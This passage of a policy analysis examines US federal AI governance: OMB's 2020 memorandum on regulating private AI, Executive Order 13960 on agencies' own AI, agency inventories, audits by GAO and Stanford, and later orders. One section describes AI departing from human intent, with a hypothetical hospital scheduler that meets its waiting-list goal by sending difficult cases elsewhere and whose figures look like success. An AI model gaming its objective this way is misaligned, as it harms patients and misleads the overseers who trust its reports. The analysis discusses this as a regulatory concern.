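At its original setting, the tool makes about half as many errors as the doctors but does more harm, because it misses ten more cancers. It would do less harm than the doctors only if a missed cancer cost less than $49,000. OMB anticipated this problem when it told agencies to ask whether an AI system changes the type of errors as well as their number.

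The presumption in favor of AI that "lessens risk" is less helpful, because OMB did not say which risk has to fall. The company could cite the total number of errors, while a patients' group could cite the missed cancers. Davis Wright Tremaine overstates the sentence by reading it as a direction to approve AI that demonstrably reduces risk, since OMB wrote only "presumably should".

Under the flexibility principle, the regulator could require any such tool to miss no more than 30 of the 200 cancers, without specifying the algorithm. The company would then choose the more sensitive setting, which misses no more cancers than the doctors do and spares 280 people a false alarm. Before approving the tool, the regulator would still have to check it against the fairness principle. If most of the 30 missed patients belonged to one ethnic group, while the doctors' misses had been evenly spread, the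 tool would introduce discrimination that the totals don't show.

### AI that departs from human intent

In Appendix A, OMB warned that when people delegate decisions to AI, the AI's pursuit of its goals may "diverge from the underlying or original human intent" and cause unintended harm. Such a warning was unusual in a regulatory document of 2020. For instance, a hospital might give a scheduling system the goal of shortening its waiting list, and the system could meet that goal by sending difficult cases elsewhere, which nobody at the hospital wanted. AI researchers call this a failure of alignment.

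OMB told regulators that their existing methods were still relevant to the problem, because anyone who delegates a decision to an employee or contractor runs a similar risk. In the final text, it added that the kind of AI, and the way it reaches decisions, "may present new demands on existing risk frameworks".

For higher-risk AI, regulators were to consider:

- the effect on individuals;
- where people would use the system;
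- whether it needed a backup, and whether one was available;
- what means existed to control its capabilities if it made an error or failed;
- how people could detect and correct its errors.

These are sensible questions, but OMB left out how to test whether a system was pursuing the wrong goal, and it did not suggest that companies report such cases. The hospital's scheduling system would also be hard to catch with this list because its figures would look like success. The list may be enough for narrow systems whose results people can check, but it is much weaker for a system that can act in many settings or that might hide what it is doing.

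### Did OMB play down the harms?

Brookings' *New White House guidance downplays important AI harms*, a commentary from December 2020, praised several parts of the memorandum, including its preference for sector-specific rules and its attention to the level of risk. But it objected that OMB had written at length about barriers to AI without covering the harms in similar detail. AI could systematize discrimination, enable large-scale corporate surveillance and shift power away from consumers and front-line workers. It could also make decisions harder for people to understand or challenge legally.

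Besides the risk of diverging goals, OMB's memorandum mentions discrimination, loss of privacy, attacks on AI systems, unclear liability and anticompetitive effects. However, it gives most of these harms only a sentence or two and hardly any examples, and it has a section on barriers to AI but none on harms. Brookings was right on this point, because a regulator looking for help with biased hiring software, for example, would have found permission to consider the problem but very little about how to deal with it.

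Brookings's second objection, that OMB had turned the ten principles into a checklist agencies had to complete before making a rule, is less accurate. The principles also apply to non-regulatory approaches, and agencies may adjust them to the case. Under the sentence Brookings quoted in support, agencies should consider new regulation only after deciding, "in light of the foregoing section", that it is necessary. That section is about encouraging innovation and comes before the principles.

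The guidance therefore supports a stronger criticism than the one its critics made. OMB told agencies to judge the need for a rule largely by its effect on innovation, before they reached the principles on fairness and safety. Agencies that wanted to regulate also had to show a need and estimate costs and benefits, while those that never proposed a rule did not have to estimate the costs of inaction.

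OMB had a reasonable case, though, for telling agencies to avoid "a precautionary approach that holds AI systems to an impossibly high standard". A regulator who asks only whether a new product could cause harm will nearly always find that it could, and may then block something safer than what people already use. In the cancer example, suppose a million people have the scan each year and the regulator holds back the improved tool for two years while it looks for a perfect one. The delay would cause 56,000 needless false alarms and prevent no missed cancers. Few of those patients would learn that a better tool had existed, so regulators hear much less about this kind of harm than about the failures of products they approved.

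This reasoning works well when the error rates are known, as with a scan-reading tool tested on thousands of past cases, but badly when nobody can yet measure the risk or when one failure could be very large and irreversible. Some precaution is easier to defend in those cases, and OMB left room for it by objecting only to "unnecessarily" precautionary rules. OMB also acknowledged that some risk lies in "not knowing what is currently unknown" but offered no method for handling it.

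### What the agencies filed

Each agency AI plan was to follow a template with five headings:

1. statutes that direct or authorize the agency to regulate AI specifically;
2. information it already collects about private-sector AI;
3. uses of AI that fall within its authority and have priority;
4. existing rules or procedures that hold AI back;
5. planned or possible rules on AI.

The agencies' plans were due on May 17, 2021. Brookings had thought they might be the most valuable part of the memorandum and had hoped Biden's appointees would use them to develop better rules. Biden left Executive Order 13859 and the memorandum in place, but most agencies seem to have done little with them.

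Researchers at Stanford University looked for the plans in late 2022 and found them for only 5 of 41 agencies. The Department of Health and Human Services listed 11 statutes and four planned actions. The Department of Energy (2021) wrote "None" under all five headings. It stated on its web page *M-21-06* (2021), dated August 15, 2021, that it had "no information in response" to the memorandum.

Agencies could easily answer "None" to the template's first question. Few statutes mention AI, so an agency that looked for powers "specifically" over AI could truthfully report none, but one that counted its general powers over products or services that now contain AI would have had much more to report. OMB did not tell agencies which reading it wanted, so the plans are hard to compare.

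The government never published a list of the agencies that had to file, so the researchers estimated the figure of 41 by working out which ones probably qualified. The duty applied to "implementing agencies" with regulatory powers, which the Select Committee's co-chairs were supposed to name. *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a review by Congress's audit office, GAO, found that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had not told agencies whether the duty covered them. If the true number was 20, the five plans would be a quarter of the total instead of about an eighth. Some agencies may also have sent OMB a plan without posting it, although the memorandum required both.

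GAO recommended that the science office send agencies a list, and the office disagreed. GAO also told the Departments of Agriculture, Homeland Security and the Interior to review their powers and file plans. All three agreed, and in 2024 they gave target dates in December of that year, more than three years after the original deadline. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that the Department of Transportation had since submitted its plan. As of July 2025, Agriculture, Homeland Security and the Interior were still among 16 agencies that had not carried out GAO's recommendations.

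The response was poor, probably because agencies did not know whether the duty applied to them, the administration that wanted the plans had left office before they were due, and OMB had set no penalty for ignoring the deadline.

### Whether it still applies, and the question of state laws

The memorandum appears to still be in force. In September 2025, GAO included it among the 14 laws, orders and guidance documents it reviewed to compile agencies' current AI requirements. OMB's two April 2025 memoranda replaced Biden-era guidance on how the government uses and buys AI, which M-21-06 does not cover. The deadline for agency plans passed long ago, so the parts that still apply are mostly advice on how to make rules.

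The second Trump administration has since taken a much harder line on state AI laws than the memorandum did. In 2020, OMB told agencies to consider how a federal rule would affect state and local action. It said they "may use their authority to address inconsistent, burdensome, and duplicative State laws" that stand in the way of a national market, but should consider not regulating where a uniform national standard was not essential. OMB could not give agencies new power to override state law. They could do so only where Congress had allowed it, usually by issuing a federal rule that replaced the state ones.

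Executive Order 14365 of December 11, 2025, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), starts from the same complaint about differing state rules but orders officials to act against them:

- The attorney general was to set up a task force within 30 days whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, mainly in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish an evaluation naming "onerous" state laws, and to make states with such laws ineligible for part of their federal broadband money, as far as the law allows.
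- Other agencies were to consider whether they could withhold discretionary grants from states that pass or enforce conflicting laws.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard that would override state ones.
- The Federal Trade Commission was to explain when federal law on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require changes to an AI model's truthful outputs.
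- White House advisers were to draft legislation to override conflicting state laws, leaving alone otherwise lawful ones on child safety, most data center matters and states' own use of AI.

In 2020, OMB told agencies to consider whether an AI system's decisions had discriminatory outcomes. But in the 2025 order, Trump cited Colorado's law against "algorithmic discrimination" as an example of a harmful state law, saying it might force models to give false results.

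In 2020, OMB wanted few new federal rules and no patchwork of state ones, but an agency that held back from regulating usually left the states free to act. That weakness helps explain the 2025 order, which tries to restrain the states before a national standard exists. The later approach relies more on lawsuits and funding conditions because the president cannot repeal a state law by executive order.

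## December 2020: the order on the government's own use of AI

On December 3, 2020, sixteen days after the November memorandum on AI outside the government, Trump signed an order on federal agencies' own use of AI. *Executive Order 13960* (2020), "Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government," appeared in the Federal Register on December 8 (85 FR 78939).

Agencies were already using AI to detect fraud, model the weather and predict when equipment would need repair. Trump encouraged them to continue, and reasoned that public acceptance of AI would depend on trust. He therefore gave agencies nine principles to follow and told them to list their AI uses every year. Most of the order's instructions use "shall", while the memorandum mostly used "should". But like the 2019 order, it provided no funding and gave nobody outside the government a right to sue if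 an agency failed to comply.

### The nine principles

The principles apply whenever an agency designs, develops, buys or uses AI.

| Principle | What an agency has to do |
|---|---|
| Lawful | Obey the Constitution and other law, including on privacy and civil rights |
| Purposeful | Look for uses whose benefits "significantly outweigh" the risks, where it can assess and manage those risks |
| Accurate | Use a system only for the kind of task its makers trained it for, and make sure it works |
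| Secure | Protect the system against weaknesses, manipulation and other attacks |
| Understandable | Make sure that experts and users can follow what the system does and produces |
| Traceable | Give named roles to people, and keep records of the design, inputs and outputs where practicable |
| Monitored | Test the system regularly against these principles, and keep a way to replace it or switch it off |
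| Transparent | Tell Congress and the public about its AI, as far as practicable and lawful |
| Accountable | Enforce safeguards, audit compliance with them and train the staff responsible |

The test of purpose is stricter than anything OMB had wanted for companies. In November, OMB had told regulators to accept some risk and to compare a new system with the one it replaced. The stricter test is defensible because people who distrust the tax office's software can't switch to another tax office, as they could with a bank.

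Under the monitoring principle, agencies "shall" test their systems regularly. They "should" also maintain mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" any system whose performance or results depart from its intended use or from the order. The word "should" makes this second provision closer to strong advice than to a requirement. The order sets no interval for the tests and no level of failure at which an agency must act.

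An agency that took the advice on switching off AI systems seriously would need a written statement of what each system was for, since otherwise nobody could show that the system had departed from it. It would also need another way to do the work once the system was off, such as staff who still knew the old procedure. An agency that had retrained all its claims clerks for other jobs, for example, could not switch off its claims system without disrupting claims processing.

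### Defense, office software and research

The order does not apply to the Defense Department or to agencies wholly within the intelligence community. Both had adopted their own AI principles earlier in 2020. It also exempts AI in national security systems at any other agency, and it lets the agency decide which systems those are. This discretion matters most at departments such as Homeland Security, where ordinary policing and national security overlap and a wrong result can get someone detained.

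Trump also exempted AI inside common commercial products, such as word processors and map navigation. He exempted research and development too, although the principles "should inform" research aimed at future government use. The exception for commercial products was sensible in 2020, when it spared agencies from listing tools such as spell-checkers, but it is harder to defend now that office software can draft letters denying people benefits.

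The order uses the five-part definition of AI in section 238(g). It defines "agency" to exclude independent regulators such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. OMB's November guidance on regulating AI outside the government had expressly included these regulators, but the order gave them no instructions on their own use of AI.

### From inventory to repair or retirement

The inventory is the part of the order with a timetable. The Federal Chief Information Officers Council, which brings together agencies' heads of information technology, was to start the process by saying what an inventory should contain. If everyone had used the full time allowed, the steps would have fallen on these dates:

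| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| The Council issues guidance | 60 days from the order | February 1, 2021 |
| Agencies list current and planned uses, and check working systems against the order | 180 days from the guidance | July 31, 2021 |
| Agencies share their inventories with each other | 60 days from the inventory | September 29, 2021 |
| Agencies publish their inventories | 120 days from the inventory | November 28, 2021 |
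| Agencies adopt plans to fix or retire systems that break the order | 120 days from the inventory | November 28, 2021 |
| Agencies "strive" to carry out the plans | 180 days from approval | May 27, 2022 |

Only uses that were neither classified nor "sensitive" had to go into the inventory, and the order does not define "sensitive".

Suppose a benefits agency has a model that reads disability claims and sends the simple ones to a fast queue. The agency trained it on claims from 2015 to 2019. Congress then adds a group of lung diseases to the law. The training data contains no such claims, and the model sends all of them to the slow queue.

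In July 2021 the agency enters the model in its inventory and tests it. The staff find that people with lung disease are waiting months longer than others with equally simple claims. The agency's use of the model breaks the accuracy principle, because these claims are unlike those in the model's training data. By the end of November, the agency must have a plan to retrain or retire the model, and the official responsible for AI must approve it. The agency then has until late May to carry out the plan, though it need only "strive" to do so within its existing resources. If 80 lung claims arrive each week, about 3,400 will go to the slow queue in the 300 days after the inventory.

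The agency could prevent nearly all of this by switching the model off in July and taking claims in the order they arrive. Under the monitoring principle, it should have the means to do so, but the inventory process doesn't require it to use them during the repair.

The Council's first template for the public inventory asked for each use's name, office, contact, summary and stage of development, and whether to withhold the entry. It had no field for the result of the agency's own review, so readers would learn very little about whether a use was consistent with the order. The 2023 version added a field for that.

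The government fell behind the order's timetable from the start. The Council's guidance is dated October 2021, about eight months late, which moved the first inventories to the spring of 2022. OMB was to post a roadmap of its planned guidance on agencies' AI by June 1, 2021. GAO counted this as done only in October 2023, when Biden issued an executive order that contained such a list. The government's personnel office had 45 days to list the programs that rotate staff between agencies, but it didn't publish the list until February 2024. One task was already done, because a federal fellowship program had set up its AI track in March 2020, nine months before Trump's order required it.

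### What three Stanford researchers could verify

Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho, the Stanford researchers who had searched for the agency AI plans, also checked whether the government had met its other AI duties. Their 2022 white paper for Stanford HAI, *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy*, covers the 2019 and 2020 orders and the AI in Government Act, which Congress passed in December 2020 to give agencies guidance and expert help on using AI. The researchers went through the three texts line by line and identified 45 requirements. Between late October and mid-November 2022, they searched public sources for evidence that the government had carried out each one.

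The paper's summary puts the share that could be verified at "less than 40%". The body is more exact but slightly inconsistent: the government had implemented 11 of the 45 requirements according to the text, but 12 according to the tables. The paper's figure of 27% matches the count of 12.

The researchers also searched 220 agencies for the inventories that the 2020 order required and found none at 168. The order applies only to agencies that have AI uses within its scope, and many small federal bodies may have had no such uses. A better measure is the group of 23 large agencies known to use AI, of which 11 had no inventory.

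An agency that published an inventory could still leave out important systems. For example, a facial recognition system used at the border was missing. Travellers already know about that system because they have to look into the camera, which weakens any argument that it is too sensitive to list.

Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) acknowledge in the conference version of the study, *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, that they could have missed steps that agencies took without publishing anything. This limit matters much more for internal tasks, such as naming a responsible official or sharing an inventory with other agencies, than for the inventories that agencies were supposed to publish, since a public list that a thorough search can't find isn't serving its purpose.

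The researchers attributed the failures to vague instructions and a shortage of staff, expertise and committed leaders. They cited an estimate that less than 2% of new machine learning PhDs went into government in 2020, against 60% into industry. They recommended that future mandates name the agencies they cover, define which AI counts, and explain how to interpret it when an agency publishes nothing. The last problem would have been the easiest to fix. If agencies with no AI had said so in one line, the public could have known whether a missing inventory was a breach.

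### The auditors' review

By September 2023 the large agencies had mostly caught up on preparing their inventories. GAO examined 23 of them and found that 20 had inventories for fiscal year 2022, listing 1,241 uses of AI in all. The other three reported no AI. NASA had the most uses, with 390, including software that helps planetary rovers choose which rocks and other specimens to study. The Commerce Department had 285, including a system that counts seabirds and seals in drone photographs. Only about 200 of the 1,241 uses were in operation, and almost half were still being planned.

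Fifteen of the 20 inventories had gaps or errors. Nine agencies listed a total of 277 research projects, which the order excludes, and these were more than a fifth of all entries. The State Department removed 15 entries after deciding that they weren't AI. The Department of Veterans Affairs gave one system's stage of development as "FDA approved" because none of the template's options fitted and there was no "other". For 353 uses, the agency either refused publication or left the question about publication blank. These are mostly clerical mistakes, but there were so many that the total of 1,241 entries is a rough guide at best.

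GAO's findings on the plans to fix or retire systems were more serious. At least eight agencies, including Homeland Security and Health and Human Services, had no such plans. NASA and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had done only part of the work. The plans were the only step in the process that could change how a system treated people, so an agency without them could publish a complete inventory and still use a faulty model.

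In 2024, several departments gave GAO target dates for finishing their plans. GAO recorded that Commerce promised to check its inventory against M-21-06. That memorandum covers the regulation of private companies' AI, so either Commerce or GAO had confused it with the December 2020 order.

### What Congress and OMB kept

The inventory became a statutory duty on December 23, 2022, under the *Advancing American AI Act* (2022). The act requires OMB to have agencies keep an inventory of current and planned AI uses, share it and publish it where practicable. The duty lasts five years, so it will expire around the start of 2028 unless Congress renews it. Congress exempted the Defense Department, as Trump had, but not independent regulators.

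The Act did not adopt the 2020 order's requirement to fix or retire faulty systems. It requires OMB to consider the order's principles when writing guidance, but an agency can meet the Act's inventory duty by listing a faulty system without fixing or retiring it.

The AI in Government Act gave OMB until September 23, 2021, to tell agencies how to buy and use AI and how to find and reduce discrimination. OMB published a draft in November 2023, after Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI, and issued the final memorandum, M-24-10, on March 28, 2024, two and a half years after the deadline.

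M-24-10 was much more demanding than the 2020 order. It required agencies, by December 1, 2024, to put minimum safeguards on AI that affected people's rights or safety and to stop using any system that did not comply, unless they obtained an extension or waiver. The benefits agency with the faulty model would therefore have had a deadline for repairing it or turning it off. Each agency also had to appoint a chief AI officer, who replaced the responsible official named under the 2020 order.

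Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025) examined 266 agencies, using public data up to October 20, 2024, and found that they had significantly improved on their record with the earlier requirements. The follow-up looked at whether agencies had appointed AI officers, published compliance plans and asked for money, so it is not evidence that their AI systems had become safer.

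Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and OMB replaced M-24-10 that April with M-25-21, "Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust." The new memorandum puts more emphasis on adopting AI quickly but keeps the chief AI officers, the yearly inventory and minimum safeguards. The safeguards now apply to "high-impact" AI, and an agency must stop using a system that does not meet them, though waivers are again possible. The Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory* cites M-25-21 and the AI in Government Act as its basis. As an independent regulator, the Federal Reserve did not have to keep an inventory under the 2020 order.

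### The newest totals

The latest government-wide inventory, for 2025, lists 3,611 uses. OMB published it on April 14, 2026, after the autumn 2025 government shutdown disrupted the original schedule. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government more than* (2026) reports that agencies had deployed or were piloting 1,818 of the uses, about half. According to FedScoop, agencies had already retired roughly 9% of the listed systems.

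Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives an increase of 105% over the 1,757 uses that OMB first announced in December 2024. Later additions brought the 2024 total to 2,133, the figure in PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies*, which makes the increase 69%. The 69% figure is better because the first 2024 count was incomplete.

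Comparisons with earlier years are less reliable. *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024, Reflecting Expanding Adoption* (Werner, 2024) reports 710 uses in the 2023 inventory, far fewer than the 1,241 GAO counted for fiscal year 2022. Agencies probably did not abandon hundreds of systems in between. GAO's figure included unpublished uses and research projects that did not belong in it. GAO's 2025 review allows a better comparison because it followed the same 11 agencies, and it found that their uses rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Changes in record-keeping alone are unlikely to explain that much growth.

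The rules for counting changed again in 2025. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) calls it "impracticable" to list every use of AI in off-the-shelf commercial products, so agencies now report many of those together in a separate document. The total of 3,611 includes only the uses that agencies reported individually, so it might leave out a chatbot that an agency bought for its whole staff but count a trial with ten users.

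Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* points out that agencies report on themselves and that some offices are unsure what to include. Some inventory entries lack a permanent identifier, so it is hard to track a system from year to year. The inventories leave out the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and any AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team. Brookings counts 41 agencies in the 2025 inventory, while OMB counts 56.

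### Whether the order is still in force

Executive Order 13960 appears to still be in force. Biden kept it, and Trump's revocation of Biden's AI order did not affect it. EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026), a page with files from May 2026, cites the order and the 2022 Act as the reasons for the inventory. An agency's web page is not conclusive, though, since the Department of Justice's *AI Inventory* attributes the inventory requirement to the revoked Biden order.

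If a president revoked the 2020 order, agencies would still have to publish inventories under the 2022 Act, and M-25-21 would still require safeguards for high-impact AI. The main loss would be that the nine principles no longer bound agencies' use of lower-risk systems. Agencies would also no longer have to fix or retire lower-risk systems that violate the principles, a duty many never carried out.
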